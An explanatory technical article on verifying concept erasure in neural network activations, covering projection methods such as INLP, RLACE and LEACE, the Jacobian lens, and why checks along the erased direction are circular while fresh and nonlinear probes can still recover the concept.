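# Checking that a concept has been erased from a neural network: readouts and output effects

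## What erasing a concept means, and the three claims that need checking

Concept erasure techniques remove one chosen piece of information from a neural network's internal state and try to leave everything else unchanged. The information might be the grammatical number of a noun or the gender of the person a text describes. Interpretability researchers use erasure as an experimental tool to study how networks arrive at their outputs, and people who work on fairness use it to keep a classifier from acting on attributes such as gender or race. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) attributes the central difficulty to entanglement, meaning that a network encodes many concepts together, often correlated ones, so an edit aimed at one tends to damage others. It is also hard to tell whether an edit worked, partly because "the concept is gone" can mean three different things.

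### Activations, directions and readouts

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents each token as a vector of numbers called an activation. BERT, the 2018 Google model used in much of the early erasure work, has 12 layers and activations of 768 numbers. Each layer updates the activations it receives. After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and those scores determine the prediction.

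In this field, a concept is a labelled property of the input or of the model's intermediate reasoning, such as "plural", "past tense" or "France". A direction is a vector w of length 1 in the space of activations. The dot product w·h (the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors) gives the coordinate of an activation h along w. Most erasure methods assume that a concept corresponds to one or a small number of directions, so that plural nouns, for example, lie further along w than singular nouns.

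A readout is any rule that takes an activation h and predicts the concept's value from it. The most common readout is a probe, a classifier that researchers train on activations with known labels. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) uses a simple probe that computes the probability that a word is singular as σ(θ·h + b), where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1 and training sets the weights θ and the offset b. Because the weights form a vector, every linear probe for a two-valued concept gives a direction w, which is θ divided by its length.

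A lens is a readout that translates an activation into scores for words in the model's vocabulary. The logit lens applies the model's own final scoring step directly to a middle-layer activation, skipping the remaining layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes a refinement called the Jacobian lens. To build it, researchers measure how a small change in a middle-layer activation shifts the final layer's activations at the same and later positions, average that effect over a thousand prompts, and then apply the scoring step. This gives each single-token word a direction in the middle layer, and a researcher can delete the direction for "Spanish" in the same way as a direction found with a probe.

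### Deleting a direction

For a unit vector w, the basic edit is

h' = h − (w·h)w

Suppose w = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1, and h = (2, 1, 3). The coordinate of h along w is 0.6×2 + 0.8×1 + 0×3 = 2. Subtracting 2w = (1.2, 1.6, 0) leaves h' = (0.8, −0.6, 3). The third number is unchanged, and the coordinate along w is now 0.6×0.8 − 0.8×0.6 = 0. This operation is an orthogonal projection, which interpretability researchers call projecting out w. It is one kind of ablation, the general term for deleting or replacing part of an activation.

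The result then depends on how w is chosen. Early work on bias in word vectors computed w from hand-picked word pairs, for example as the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". Later methods use labelled data to learn what to delete.

### How INLP, RLACE and LEACE find what to delete

A toy activation with two coordinates shows the differences. Let Z be grammatical number, with +1 for plural and −1 for singular, each equally likely. Let N be an unrelated quantity that is −1, 0 or +1 with equal probability, and let the activation be (Z + N, N).

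*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which works in rounds. Each round trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, then projects every activation onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors to which its weights give a score of zero. For a two-valued concept with classifier weights θ, this means multiplying by I − θθᵀ/(θᵀθ), the matrix form of the formula above. The next round starts from the edited activations, and the process repeats until no new classifier does better than always guessing the most common label. One round is rarely enough because several directions can each carry part of the concept.

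In the toy case, a max-margin classifier finds that the first number minus the second equals Z exactly, so its direction is proportional to (1, −1). Projecting that out leaves (N + Z/2, N + Z/2). That classifier no longer works, but the sign of either remaining number still predicts Z two times in three. A second round deletes the direction (1, 1) and leaves (0, 0), removing N along with Z. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar effect at full scale. Using INLP to remove a word's grammatical role, a concept with 41 labels, from BERT's last layer deleted 738 of the 768 dimensions.

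RLACE, from Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, sets up a contest over a fixed budget of k directions. A linear predictor adjusts its weights to lower its error on the concept, while an eraser adjusts a projection matrix P, which may delete at most k directions, to raise that error:

min over θ, max over P, of Σ loss(concept label, prediction from θ·Px)

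The set of projection matrices is awkward to search because it is not convex. The average of two projections is usually not a projection. RLACE therefore lets P range over the smallest convex set that contains them, the Fantope, which consists of symmetric matrices with eigenvalues between 0 and 1 and a fixed trace. The algorithm alternates between a gradient step on θ with P fixed and a gradient step on P with θ fixed, and after each step on P it moves P back to the nearest point of the Fantope.

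INLP deletes the direction that the current classifier found most useful, whereas RLACE looks for the deletion after which the best possible linear predictor does worst. For linear regression, Ravfogel and colleagues proved that the two methods generally choose different directions: the best single direction to delete is the covariance between activation and label, but INLP starts with the regression weights. In the toy case, the covariance points along (1, 0), so the best deletion with k = 1 removes the first number. That leaves (0, N), from which nothing can predict Z, and N survives in one of its two places. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports a similar result on real word vectors. One projection along the difference between the average vectors of the two classes blocked linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the remaining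 space less.

LEACE needs neither rounds nor a contest. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula that makes the average activation the same for every value of the concept, which turns out to be exactly the condition for defeating all linear readouts, and among the edits that do so it picks the one that moves activations least on average. The computation has three steps:

1. Whiten the activations: subtract their mean and rescale the space with a matrix W, so that they vary equally in every direction and no two coordinates are correlated.
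2. Project out the directions in which the whitened activations still covary with the concept. For a two-valued concept there is at most one such direction, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out.
3. Undo the whitening.

In symbols, r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[x]), where P here projects onto the directions from step 2 and W⁺ reverses W. In the toy case, the formula subtracts the second number from the first to get Z, then removes Z from the first number alone, which leaves (N, N). The average squared change is 1, compared with 5/3 for deleting the first number. A projection like this, which measures one direction and subtracts along another, is called oblique, and the simple formula h − (w·h)w does not cover it.

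All three methods make linear edits and target linear readouts. More recent methods also target nonlinear traces. The MANCE algorithm of Avitan and colleagues trains a small neural network as a probe, uses the probe's gradient to find a separate direction for each activation, and restricts each step to directions in which nearby natural activations vary.

### Why researchers erase concepts

Many erasure experiments test whether a model uses information that it evidently encodes. A probe cannot settle this, because it shows only that its own classifier can find the information. Elazar and colleagues reasoned that if a property matters for a task, removing it should hurt performance on that task. In BERT's last layer, a linear probe could tell whether a word begins a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, against 59.3% for always guessing the more common answer. After they erased that information, BERT's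 accuracy at predicting words went from 94.0% to 94.2%. BERT therefore does not seem to use the phrase-boundary information in its last layer to predict words.

The older motive for erasing a concept is to reduce bias. Ravfogel and colleagues were thinking of hiring and loan decisions, where a text classifier should not condition on race, gender or age. They take a trained network, insert an erasure step just before its last linear layer, and retrain only that layer on the edited activations.

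Erasure can also test an explanation of how a model works. The Anthropic researchers proposed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 carries out multi-step reasoning through the directions that the Jacobian lens picks out. To test this, they projected out the ten most active lens directions at each position, sparing those for words the model was about to output. When they did this across the widest band of layers, accuracy fell to near zero on questions that need an unspoken intermediate fact, such as the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Performance on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions barely dropped. A collapse on both kinds of task would have cast doubt on the explanation.

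### Three claims under one word

A researcher masks "goes" in the sentence "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies" and has a model predict the missing word. The model should give "goes" a higher probability than "go", which requires using the number of "boy", not "keys". The researcher then edits the activation at "boy" and claims the edit has erased grammatical number.

A claim that a concept has been erased may mean only that every edited activation has coordinate zero along a given direction w. The projection formula guarantees this for any w, even one drawn at random, so the claim describes the edit and is not evidence about the concept. The direction w also may not represent the concept faithfully. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can put weight on features that merely correlate with the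 concept, even when the concept's own features would give perfect accuracy. Zeroing activations along such a probe's direction removes a mixture of the concept's features and the correlated ones.

A stronger claim is that no readout of a stated class can recover number from the edited activation. Researchers call the activation guarded against that class when no readout in the class beats a constant guess. The class must be stated because the result depends on it. In the 2020 INLP experiments, which used word vectors rather than a full language model, a linear classifier separated male-biased from female-biased words with 100% accuracy before erasure and 49.3% after 35 rounds. A small nonlinear network trained on the same edited vectors still reached 85.0%.

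Interpretability researchers usually care most about the claim that the model no longer uses grammatical number, meaning its preference between "go" and "goes" no longer depends on whether the subject is singular or plural. This claim is about what the model does when it continues running with the edited activation, since readouts are not part of the model's own computation.

A model can still use a concept that can no longer be recovered from one of its representations, as Lasri and colleagues found in experiments on BERT. A linear probe can predict grammatical number almost perfectly from the subject noun's representation in every layer. When the team used INLP to erase number at the noun until they could no longer extract it, verb agreement suffered only if they did so in the first eight layers. By the later layers, BERT has already passed the information to the verb's position, mostly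 by way of other words.

Before any edit, the noun's grammatical number can be read from its activation at layer 10, but the model no longer needs that copy to choose the verb and doesn't use it. After the edit, linear probes can't recover number there, but the model still prefers "goes", so it is still using number.

The second half of this compares two places, since the number information in use is at the verb while the probes fail at the noun. A claim of removal must therefore specify layers and positions as well as a class of readouts. But even within a single activation, one of the two claims can be true while the other is false. Suppose the noun's activation held number in two coordinates and later layers read only one of them. Deleting that coordinate would stop those layers from using number, but a probe could still read it perfectly from the other. Or suppose the activation held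 number only in whether two coordinates had the same sign. Every linear probe would then be at chance, while the later layers, which are nonlinear, could compare the signs and choose the right verb.

BERT is small by present standards, but current models show both gaps too. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the word "Spanish" appeared in the Jacobian lens when Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage. Replacing the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one changed the model's answer when the researchers asked which language the passage was in. The same swap had no effect when they asked the model to continue the passage, which it did in fluent Spanish, so the continuation did not depend on what the lens had found. The opposite case involved text with a fixed line width. Claude broke its lines at about the right column, which requires some running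 count of characters, but no number appeared in the lens.

If an activation contained no information about number in any form, nothing computed from that activation alone could depend on number. *LEACE* argues that, in practice, guardedness limits what a model can do with a concept provided that the class of readouts is expressive enough relative to the model. Linear probes do not obviously meet that condition when the model processes the activation through a stack of nonlinear layers. Even if the activation held no trace of the concept, the model could still use copies held elsewhere.

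### A five-number example

An artificial activation small enough to work by hand keeps these possibilities apart. Let Z, S and A be independent, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. Z is the concept; one can read it as plural (+1) or singular (−1). S and A are unrelated properties of the input. The activation is

h = (2Z, Z, S, A, AZ)

A plural word with S = −1 and A = −1 has h = (2, 1, −1, −1, −1). Its singular counterpart, with S and A unchanged, has h = (−2, −1, −1, −1, 1).

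The first coordinate is a strong copy of the concept, and the second is a weaker copy. The third holds S, which a careful erasure should leave unchanged. The last two, A and AZ, are each uncorrelated with Z, but their product is A·AZ = Z, because A² = 1.

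## Why a check along the erased direction cannot fail

The simplest readout for number in this activation is the sign of the first coordinate, which classifies every word correctly. Its direction is w = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). Suppose a researcher projects out w and then runs the same readout again to see whether the erasure worked. This is a same-direction check, which tests an erasure with the direction or probe that defined it. The formula for the edit determines the result in advance.

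### The proof

Take the dot product of w with the edited activation h' = h − (w·h)w:

w·h' = w·h − (w·h)(w·w) = 0

The last step uses only the fact that w has length 1, so w·w = 1. The result therefore holds for every input and every unit vector, regardless of the data, the network or the concept.

The same goes for a trained probe. Its weights are θ = cw, where c is their length, so θ·h' is also zero. The probability σ(θ·h' + b) becomes σ(b) for every word, and the probe assigns every word the same label. If half the words are plural, its accuracy is exactly 50%, and a results table will show a fall from 100% to chance. If 70% of the words are singular, the accuracy will be 70% or 30%, depending on the sign of b.

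In the example, the edit turns the plural word (2, 1, −1, −1, −1) into (0, 1, −1, −1, −1), and its singular counterpart (−2, −1, −1, −1, 1) into (0, −1, −1, −1, 1). The old readout gives 0 for both. But the second coordinate still equals Z for every word, so its sign shows whether the word is singular or plural, and the concept is as easy to recover as it was before the edit.

An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. A correctly coded projection always passes a check along the direction it erased, whether the concept is gone or a perfect copy remains. Passing is therefore not evidence that the concept was removed.

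Oblique edits don't escape this. If the edit subtracts along u instead of w, then h' = h − (w·h)u and w·h' = (w·h)(1 − w·u), which is zero whenever w·u = 1. LEACE's edit in the two-coordinate toy case has this form, with w = (1, −1) and u = (1, 0). (LEACE also subtracts the mean first, so in general the coordinate goes to its average value instead of zero, which is just as constant.)

### What a check can share with the erasure

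A check overlaps most with the erasure when it reuses the erased vector itself. It can also share the data used to produce the erasure, or only the kind of readout, and each overlap leaves something different untested.

A check along w tests nothing off the line through w, and how much that matters depends on which w the training found. In the five-number example, a max-margin probe picks the direction (2, 1, 0, 0, 0)/√5 because it uses both copies of the concept. Projecting out that direction deletes both copies. A probe with a penalty on the sum of its absolute weights puts all its weight on the first coordinate, because that gives the same score with less total weight. Projecting out that direction leaves the second copy intact. Each probe is perfect before its own direction is erased and at chance afterward, so the check gives identical results for an erasure that removed every linear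 copy and one that missed a perfect copy.

**The same training data.** The researcher trains another probe on the labelled sample that defined the erasure. This tests whether the first direction was the only one, and in the example the probe would find the second coordinate. For some erasure methods, though, the outcome is again fixed. Training one more linear classifier after INLP mostly repeats INLP's stopping rule. LEACE equalises the class averages only in the sample it is fitted to, so a linear probe trained on that sample is bound to fail. Fresh words from the same language will have slightly different averages, and the researcher has to test on such words to find out whether the difference matters.

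When the erasure and the probe use the same sample, the same accidental correlations can also affect both. If most plural nouns in the sample follow "these" and most singular ones follow "this", the erasure and the probe may both be tracking the word before the noun.

Suppose the check uses new data and a new probe, but both the probe and the erasure are linear. After the edit that deletes both copies, the activation is (0, 0, S, A, AZ). Every coordinate now has the same average for plural and singular words, so a linear probe trained with the usual loss learns nothing, however much data it gets. But Z can still be recovered by multiplying the last two coordinates.

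Trained networks also show this gap. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) reports that nonlinear probes found demographic information that linear probes had missed in classifiers that detect edema on chest X-rays. After one removal method matched summary statistics between the demographic groups, the attribute was still recoverable, with scores between 0.650 and 0.853, where 0.5 is chance. These were exploratory runs with one training seed, so the exact range may not hold up.

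### An adversary at chance

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, ran an experiment that comes close to isolating the effect of reusing a probe. They trained a small recurrent network to turn a tweet into a vector, from which a classifier predicted the tweet's sentiment. They trained a second classifier, the adversary, to predict from the same vector whether the tweet was in African-American or Standard American English, which they used as a proxy for the author's race. A gradient-reversal layer flipped the adversary's training signal before it reached the network, so each training step improved the adversary while changing the network to make the adversary do worse. They trained on 166,000 tweets and tested on 10,000, balanced so that guessing would score 50%.

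The adversary's accuracy soon dropped to around 50% and stayed there. After 50 passes through the data it was 49.0%, which looks like complete removal. The researchers then stopped training the network and trained a new classifier on its vectors, using the same architecture and the same tweets. The new classifier reached 56.0%, compared with 64.5% when the network was trained without an adversary, so adversarial training had removed over half of the recoverable signal but not all of it. The pattern was the same for three other combinations of task and attribute, where new classifiers scored between 57.3% and 63.1%.

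The network isn't applying a projection, so this adversary's accuracy isn't mathematically guaranteed to fall to chance. Training has a similar effect, though, because it keeps adjusting the network until this one adversary, whose weights are also constantly updated, fails. A classifier trained afterwards works on vectors that no longer change. This plausibly explains the gap, but Elazar and Goldberg called it surprising and did not establish its cause.

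They ruled out the explanation that the network had fully removed the concept from its representations of the training tweets but failed to do so for new ones. New classifiers trained on 90% of the training tweets and tested on the other 10% still scored between 58.1% and 64.3% across the four combinations. The team also tried larger adversaries, heavier weighting and several adversaries at once. Five adversaries worked best for race on the sentiment task, but a new classifier still scored 54.8%.

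Elazar and Goldberg concluded that nobody should trust the adversary's score without verifying it with a separately trained classifier, preferably on unseen data. When they applied their own classifier to 166,000 new tweets, its accuracy rose to 59.7%. They also criticised an earlier paper on private text representations for reporting only the adversary's accuracy.

Tests on unseen data can also cast doubt on a recovered signal. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019), including Elazar, re-examined the gender and age experiments. After adversarial training, their classifiers recovered both attributes at about 53.5% on held-out tweets from the original collection. On most other samples, including hotel reviews and social media posts, accuracy was close to 50%, though it was 55.1% for age on blogs. Accuracy also dropped for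 the network trained without an adversary, where the classifier's accuracy on age fell from 67.9% on the original collection to 51.0% or lower on the other three sources.

Barrett and colleagues concluded that the classifiers had picked up correlations specific to one sample. A probe that uses the same sample as the erasure can therefore miss a concept that appears in other text, or find a "concept" that exists only in that sample. Barrett and colleagues did not retest the race results, and they described their findings as independent of the 2018 paper's main point, that adversarial training does not always remove bias.

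### Debiased word vectors

With word vectors, the check was circular for an algebraic reason. In 2016, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues measured a word's gender bias by its dot product with the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". Their debiasing method sets each neutral word's coordinate along a gender direction to zero and makes the word equally close to both members of pairs such as "he" and "she". If a word has the same dot product with both vectors, its dot product with their difference is zero, so the measured bias must be zero. Jieyu Zhao and colleagues (2018) used the same definition of bias but trained new vectors that concentrated gender information in the last coordinate, which a user could then drop.

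Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested both sets of vectors with readouts that do not rely on the gender direction. They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words according to the original vectors, leaving out words like "mother" that are gendered by definition. They then split these words into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby vectors without using labels. They also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 strongly biased words and tested it on 4,000 others.

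| Vectors | Clusters matching gender | Nonlinear classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Bolukbasi and colleagues, before debiasing | 99.9% | 98.25% |
| Bolukbasi and colleagues, after debiasing | 92.5% | 88.88% |
| Ordinary vectors trained on the same text as Zhao and colleagues' | 100% | 98.65% |
| Zhao and colleagues, debiased | 85.6% | 96.53% |

The reason the clusters survive is easy to see from the projection formula. For two words with vectors p and q, the dot product after the edit is

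p'·q' = p·q − (w·p)(w·q)

If both word vectors have length 1 and a coordinate of 0.2 along w, and their dot product is 0.6, the edit lowers the dot product only to 0.56. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg observed that most pairs of words keep their previous similarity, so the geometry stays largely the same.

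The result is limited because the words came from the extremes of the scale, where recovery should be easiest, and their gender labels came from the original gender direction. The experiment therefore shows that the rest of a word's vector predicts which side of the deleted direction the word used to be on. This refutes a claim of erasure, but it is weaker evidence about bias across the whole vocabulary. A separate test on a list of professions gave a similar result. In the Bolukbasi vectors, the correlation between a profession's original bias and the number of male-biased words among its neighbours was 0.747 before debiasing and 0.606 after.

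### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens makes the same trap easy to fall into with current models, because it supplies a readout and a direction to delete in one step. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines the lens at layer ℓ through the matrix

J = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

The matrix inside the brackets has one entry for each pairing of a number in the layer-ℓ activation at position t with a number in the final activation at position t′. E averages the matrix over prompts, source positions t, and positions t′ from t onwards. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) analyse J as a first-order (linear) approximation of everything the later layers do.

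The model scores tokens by multiplying the final activation by a matrix W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Replacing the later layers with J gives the raw scores W_U J h. The rows of W_U J are the lens vectors, and a word's raw score is v·h, where v is that word's row. The full lens also normalises Jh before applying W_U, then converts the scores into probabilities.

Lens vectors don't have length 1, so ablating a word means computing

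h' = h − (v·h / v·v) v

and the word's new raw score is v·h' = v·h − (v·h / v·v)(v·v) = 0. A researcher who deletes the "Spanish" vector, applies the lens at the same layer and finds no score for "Spanish" has confirmed a line of algebra.

In a typical model, the normalisation divides the whole activation by one positive number, which leaves a zero score at zero. It also multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor, which may make the score nonzero. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) folds the linear parts of the normalisation into each word's row before computing the lens vectors. Folding in learned factors of this kind keeps a zero score at zero. Words with negative scores still rank below "Spanish", so its rank after the edit depends on how every other word scores.

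Deleting one lens vector can leave most of a concept's representation in place. Anthropic's researchers built vectors for a range of concepts from Claude's activations and approximated each one with 16 lens vectors. The approximation captured a median of only 6–7% of the concept vector's variance, although that small part had most of the effect when the model had to name the concept. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, written at the company's request, predicts that ablating lens vectors will remove only a fraction of the concept, because they are noisy approximations of the directions the model uses.

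#### Related words

Scores for related words are more informative. There are more lens vectors than dimensions, so they can't all be perpendicular, and deleting one word's vector v changes the score of another word with vector s:

s·h' = s·h − (v·h)(s·v) / (v·v)

Suppose v = (1, 0, 0) stands for "Spanish", s = (0.6, 0.8, 0) for "Spain", and h = (3, 2, 1). Before the edit, "Spanish" scores 3 and "Spain" scores 3.4. The edit leaves h' = (0, 2, 1), which gives "Spanish" 0 and "Spain" 1.6.

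The drop of 1.8 for "Spain" was predictable from the overlap between the two vectors, so it is no more evidence of erasure than the zero is. The remaining 1.6 is informative because it depends on a part of the activation that the edit didn't touch. If "Spain", "Madrid" and "español" all still score highly, the model probably still represents something Spanish. Low scores for all of them would be only modest evidence of removal, since the scores come from the same matrix J and cover only what single words can express.

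#### Later layers

A lens reading at a later layer is even less circular. Each layer adds an update to the activation it receives, so after the next layer the activation is h' plus an update computed from h' and from other positions. If that layer's lens vector for "Spanish" is v₂, the score there is v₂·h' + v₂·update. If v₂ is close to v, the edit keeps the first term near zero, but the second term can still vary. Later layers may copy the concept from another position or rebuild it from what the edit left. The further the reading is from the edit, the more of the score comes from these updates.

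The Anthropic team found evidence that models do rebuild concepts. On 90 two-step questions, they swapped an unspoken intermediate concept for another, but only in the part of its representation outside the lens vectors. The answer changed to match the new concept on 28% of the questions. When they also held the concept's lens coordinates at their original values, the figure fell to 6%, so most of the effect depended on later layers writing the new concept into the lens coordinates.

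If a researcher deletes the vector at every layer in a band, readings along it at those layers must be zero, so only readings above the band can reveal a recovery. The Anthropic team judged its broad ablation by the model's answers rather than by such readings, and compared the results with those from deleting random directions.

### What the check is good for

A same-direction check is worth running as a test of the code. Suppose someone forgets to rescale w = (3, 4, 0) to length 1 and applies the formula to h = (2, 1, 3). The dot product w·h is 10, so the edit subtracts (30, 40, 0) and leaves h' = (−28, −39, 3). Now w·h' is −240, so the edit has reversed the coordinate's sign and made it 24 times larger. A probe trained on these edited activations could still predict the concept perfectly, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the concept is hard to erase. Computing w·h' would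 expose the mistake, because a correct edit makes it 0.

Overlapping directions cause a subtler error. With the vectors for "Spanish" and "Spain" above, deleting "Spanish" and then "Spain" turns (3, 2, 1) into (0, 2, 1) and then into (−0.96, 0.72, 1). "Spain" now scores zero, but "Spanish" scores −0.96 because the second deletion reintroduced a component along "Spanish". The correct edit projects out both directions together and leaves (0, 0, 1). After ablating ten lens vectors, checking all ten scores would reveal this error.

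The same calculation detects an edit that was applied at the wrong layer or that skipped some positions. It also helps to record w·h before the edit, because if that value was already near zero, the erasure barely changed anything.

The check is more informative when the researcher edits the model's weights. The researcher might try to alter every component that writes into the activations so that none of them can write along w. If the running model's activations still have a nonzero coordinate along w, the researcher missed a component.

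## Independent readouts: what a newly trained probe can and cannot show

A fresh probe avoids the circularity because it is a new classifier trained on the edited activations, so it can detect the concept wherever the edit left it. If it succeeds on new data, the concept is still recoverable, but the conclusion to draw from a failure depends on the type of classifier and how well it was trained.

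### Guardedness

To define failure exactly, choose a class of predictors, such as all linear ones, and a loss, which is a number that measures how bad a prediction is given the true label. A predictor that ignores the activation makes the same guess for every word. *LEACE* calls the lowest expected loss of any such constant guess the trivially attainable loss:

L₀ = min over b of E[loss(b, Z)]

An activation X guards the concept Z against the class if, for every loss under consideration,

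min over f in the class of E[loss(f(X), Z)] = L₀

Suppose half the words are plural and the loss is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the predictor assigns to the correct label. The best constant guess is 50% for each label, which gives a loss of ln 2, or about 0.693. Guardedness means that no predictor in the class has a lower loss.

The expectation is over every input the network might receive, and the minimum is over every predictor in the class. A newly trained probe is one predictor tested on one sample of inputs. A loss clearly below 0.693 on enough new data refutes guardedness, but a loss that stays at 0.693 may only mean that the probe was trained badly.

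### LEACE's theorem

The theorem in *LEACE* concerns linear predictors, f(x) = b + Wx, and losses that are convex in the prediction, such as cross-entropy and squared error. A loss is convex if its value at the average of several predictions never exceeds the average of their losses.

For this combination, X guards Z exactly when the average activation is the same for every value of the concept. An equivalent condition is that every coordinate has zero covariance with the label, because

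Cov(Xᵢ, Zⱼ) = P(Z = j) · (E[Xᵢ | Z = j] − E[Xᵢ])

where Zⱼ is 1 for words with label j and 0 for all others.

Suppose every class has the same average activation. If we replace each word's activation with the average for its class, the expected loss of any linear predictor cannot rise, because the loss is convex and the predictor's output at the average activation is the average of its outputs. Since the class averages are equal, the predictor now makes the same guess for every word. Its original expected loss was therefore no lower than that of a constant guess.

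If the singular and plural averages differ, a logistic probe can beat the best constant guess. Suppose singular is coded as 0 and plural as 1, and the probe starts at that guess, with all its weights at zero. The gradient of the expected cross-entropy with respect to the weights is then −Cov(X, label), which is nonzero because the averages differ. A small step in the direction of the covariance therefore lowers the loss.

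### A fresh linear probe after LEACE

LEACE makes the class averages equal, so training a linear probe afterwards mostly re-tests the theorem. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* ran this check on CelebA, a collection of 202,599 face photographs labeled for 40 attributes such as smiling. The researchers used LEACE to erase attributes from the activations of four image encoders released between 2021 and 2023. They scored probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random photograph with the attribute above a random one without it.

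Linear probes trained and tested on the data used to fit LEACE scored exactly 0.5 every time, as the theorem requires. Those trained and tested on photographs of other people averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the encoder. The small excess over 0.5 comes from error in estimating the class averages. For a strong concept, the squared size of the difference that remains between these averages in new data (after whitening) scales with d/n, where d is the number of dimensions (768 here) and n is the number of fitting examples (roughly 93,000).

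With little data, the excess can be large. In *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, Razdan and Balamurugan (2026) used LEACE to erase traits such as sycophancy from three 2024 language models. They fitted it on only 120 activations at a time, each with more than a thousand dimensions. On held-out examples, newly trained linear probes averaged 89.3% balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on the two classes) before the edit and 66.3% after it.

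A newly trained linear probe is a harder test for edits that aren't designed to equalise the averages, such as deleting only the first coordinate in the five-number example.

### No linear signal, full recovery

Once an edit has deleted both copies of number, the activation in that example is (0, 0, S, A, AZ), with equal class averages, so the theorem applies. The last two coordinates take four equally likely pairs of values:

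| Number | A | Coordinates 4 and 5 | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural | +1 | (1, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| Plural | −1 | (−1, −1) | 1 | −2 |
| Singular | +1 | (1, −1) | −1 | 0 |
| Singular | −1 | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0 |

The product shows whether each word is singular or plural. Even a linear rule does better than guessing. Calling a word plural if the sum exceeds 1 is correct in three rows out of four (75%).

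This is consistent with the theorem, which bounds convex losses, because accuracy is not a convex loss. The three correct rows are 1 from the threshold, while the incorrect row is 3 away on the wrong side. When the two classes are equally common and have equal averages, the total distances on the right and wrong sides are equal for any linear score. Under a convex loss, the one large miss therefore raises the total loss at least as much as the three narrow successes lower it. A logistic probe that used the sum minus 1 as its score would have a cross-entropy of 0.997, well above the 0.693 of a constant guess, so training moves away from this rule and towards the constant guess.

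Accuracy can be much higher than 75% even when a concept is linearly guarded. Suppose an activation is a single value that equals −1 for every singular word, +1 for 98% of plural words and −99 for the other 2%. Both classes average −1, so grammatical number is linearly guarded. With equally many singular and plural words, a threshold at zero still classifies 99% of them correctly, and its AUROC is 0.98. Real activations are unlikely to be this lopsided, but a probe's accuracy alone can't establish or refute linear guardedness.

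#### Readers that know something else

The signal also reappears if the reader knows A. Among words with A = +1, the fifth coordinate is Z, and among words with A = −1 it is −Z. A linear probe trained on either group alone would predict Z perfectly within that group.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* found a weaker version of this in 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The images were meant for diagnosing a collapsed lung, and the concept to erase was whether they showed a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. After LEACE, a logistic probe that also received the diagnosis detected tubes with an AUROC of 0.606 among images with the same diagnosis. Some of this was estimation error, but the probe still scored 0.564 and 0.530 in the two diagnosis groups when the researchers fitted LEACE on the same activations that they tested, which made the guarantee hold exactly.

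If a linear eraser hides the tube but keeps the diagnosis linearly readable, it must make the diagnosis score depend on the tube. Suppose a linear score averages 1 for images with a collapsed lung and 0 for the rest, whether or not there is a tube. About 88% of images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of images without a tube, so the score would average 0.88 and 0.11 in the two groups. Linear guardedness requires those averages to be equal. An eraser can equalise them only by removing the lung signal or by making the score differ with the tube among images with the same diagnosis.

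#### Classifiers trained on the edited activations

*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) examines whether the predictions of a classifier trained for a different task on the edited activations can reveal the erased concept. A log-linear classifier computes a linear score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. If no log-linear classifier can recover gender from the edited activations, then under certain assumptions the predictions of a two-way sentiment classifier can't reveal it either, but those of a classifier with more than two classes can reveal it completely.

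If each row of the table above has its own label, a four-way linear classifier can be trained with the scores x₄ + x₅, −x₄ − x₅, x₄ − x₅ and x₅ − x₄, where x₄ and x₅ are the last two coordinates. The highest score always picks the right row, and the row determines whether the word is plural. The two-way result also depends on its assumptions, as the threshold rule shows. That rule is a two-way linear classifier, and every word it classifies as plural is plural.

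A language model's final scoring step is a log-linear classifier with one class per token. If a researcher erases a concept just before that step so that linear probes can't find it, the predicted words could still depend on it.

### What nonlinear probes recover

On the same CelebA photographs where held-out linear probes scored at most 0.554 after LEACE, small neural networks scored between 0.863 and 0.903.

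Avitan and colleagues found a similar gap in 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, released between 2023 and 2025. They erased three concepts from middle-layer activations: the gender of the person in a short biography, whether a response was safe, and sycophancy. For each model and concept, they trained a two-layer network with 128 hidden units on 7,200 edited activations and tested it on 2,400 others. After LEACE, the probe's accuracy was on average about 18 points higher than always guessing the most common label, and after INLP it was about 14 points higher. The results differed by concept, and linear methods had already removed sycophancy about as well as this probe could measure.

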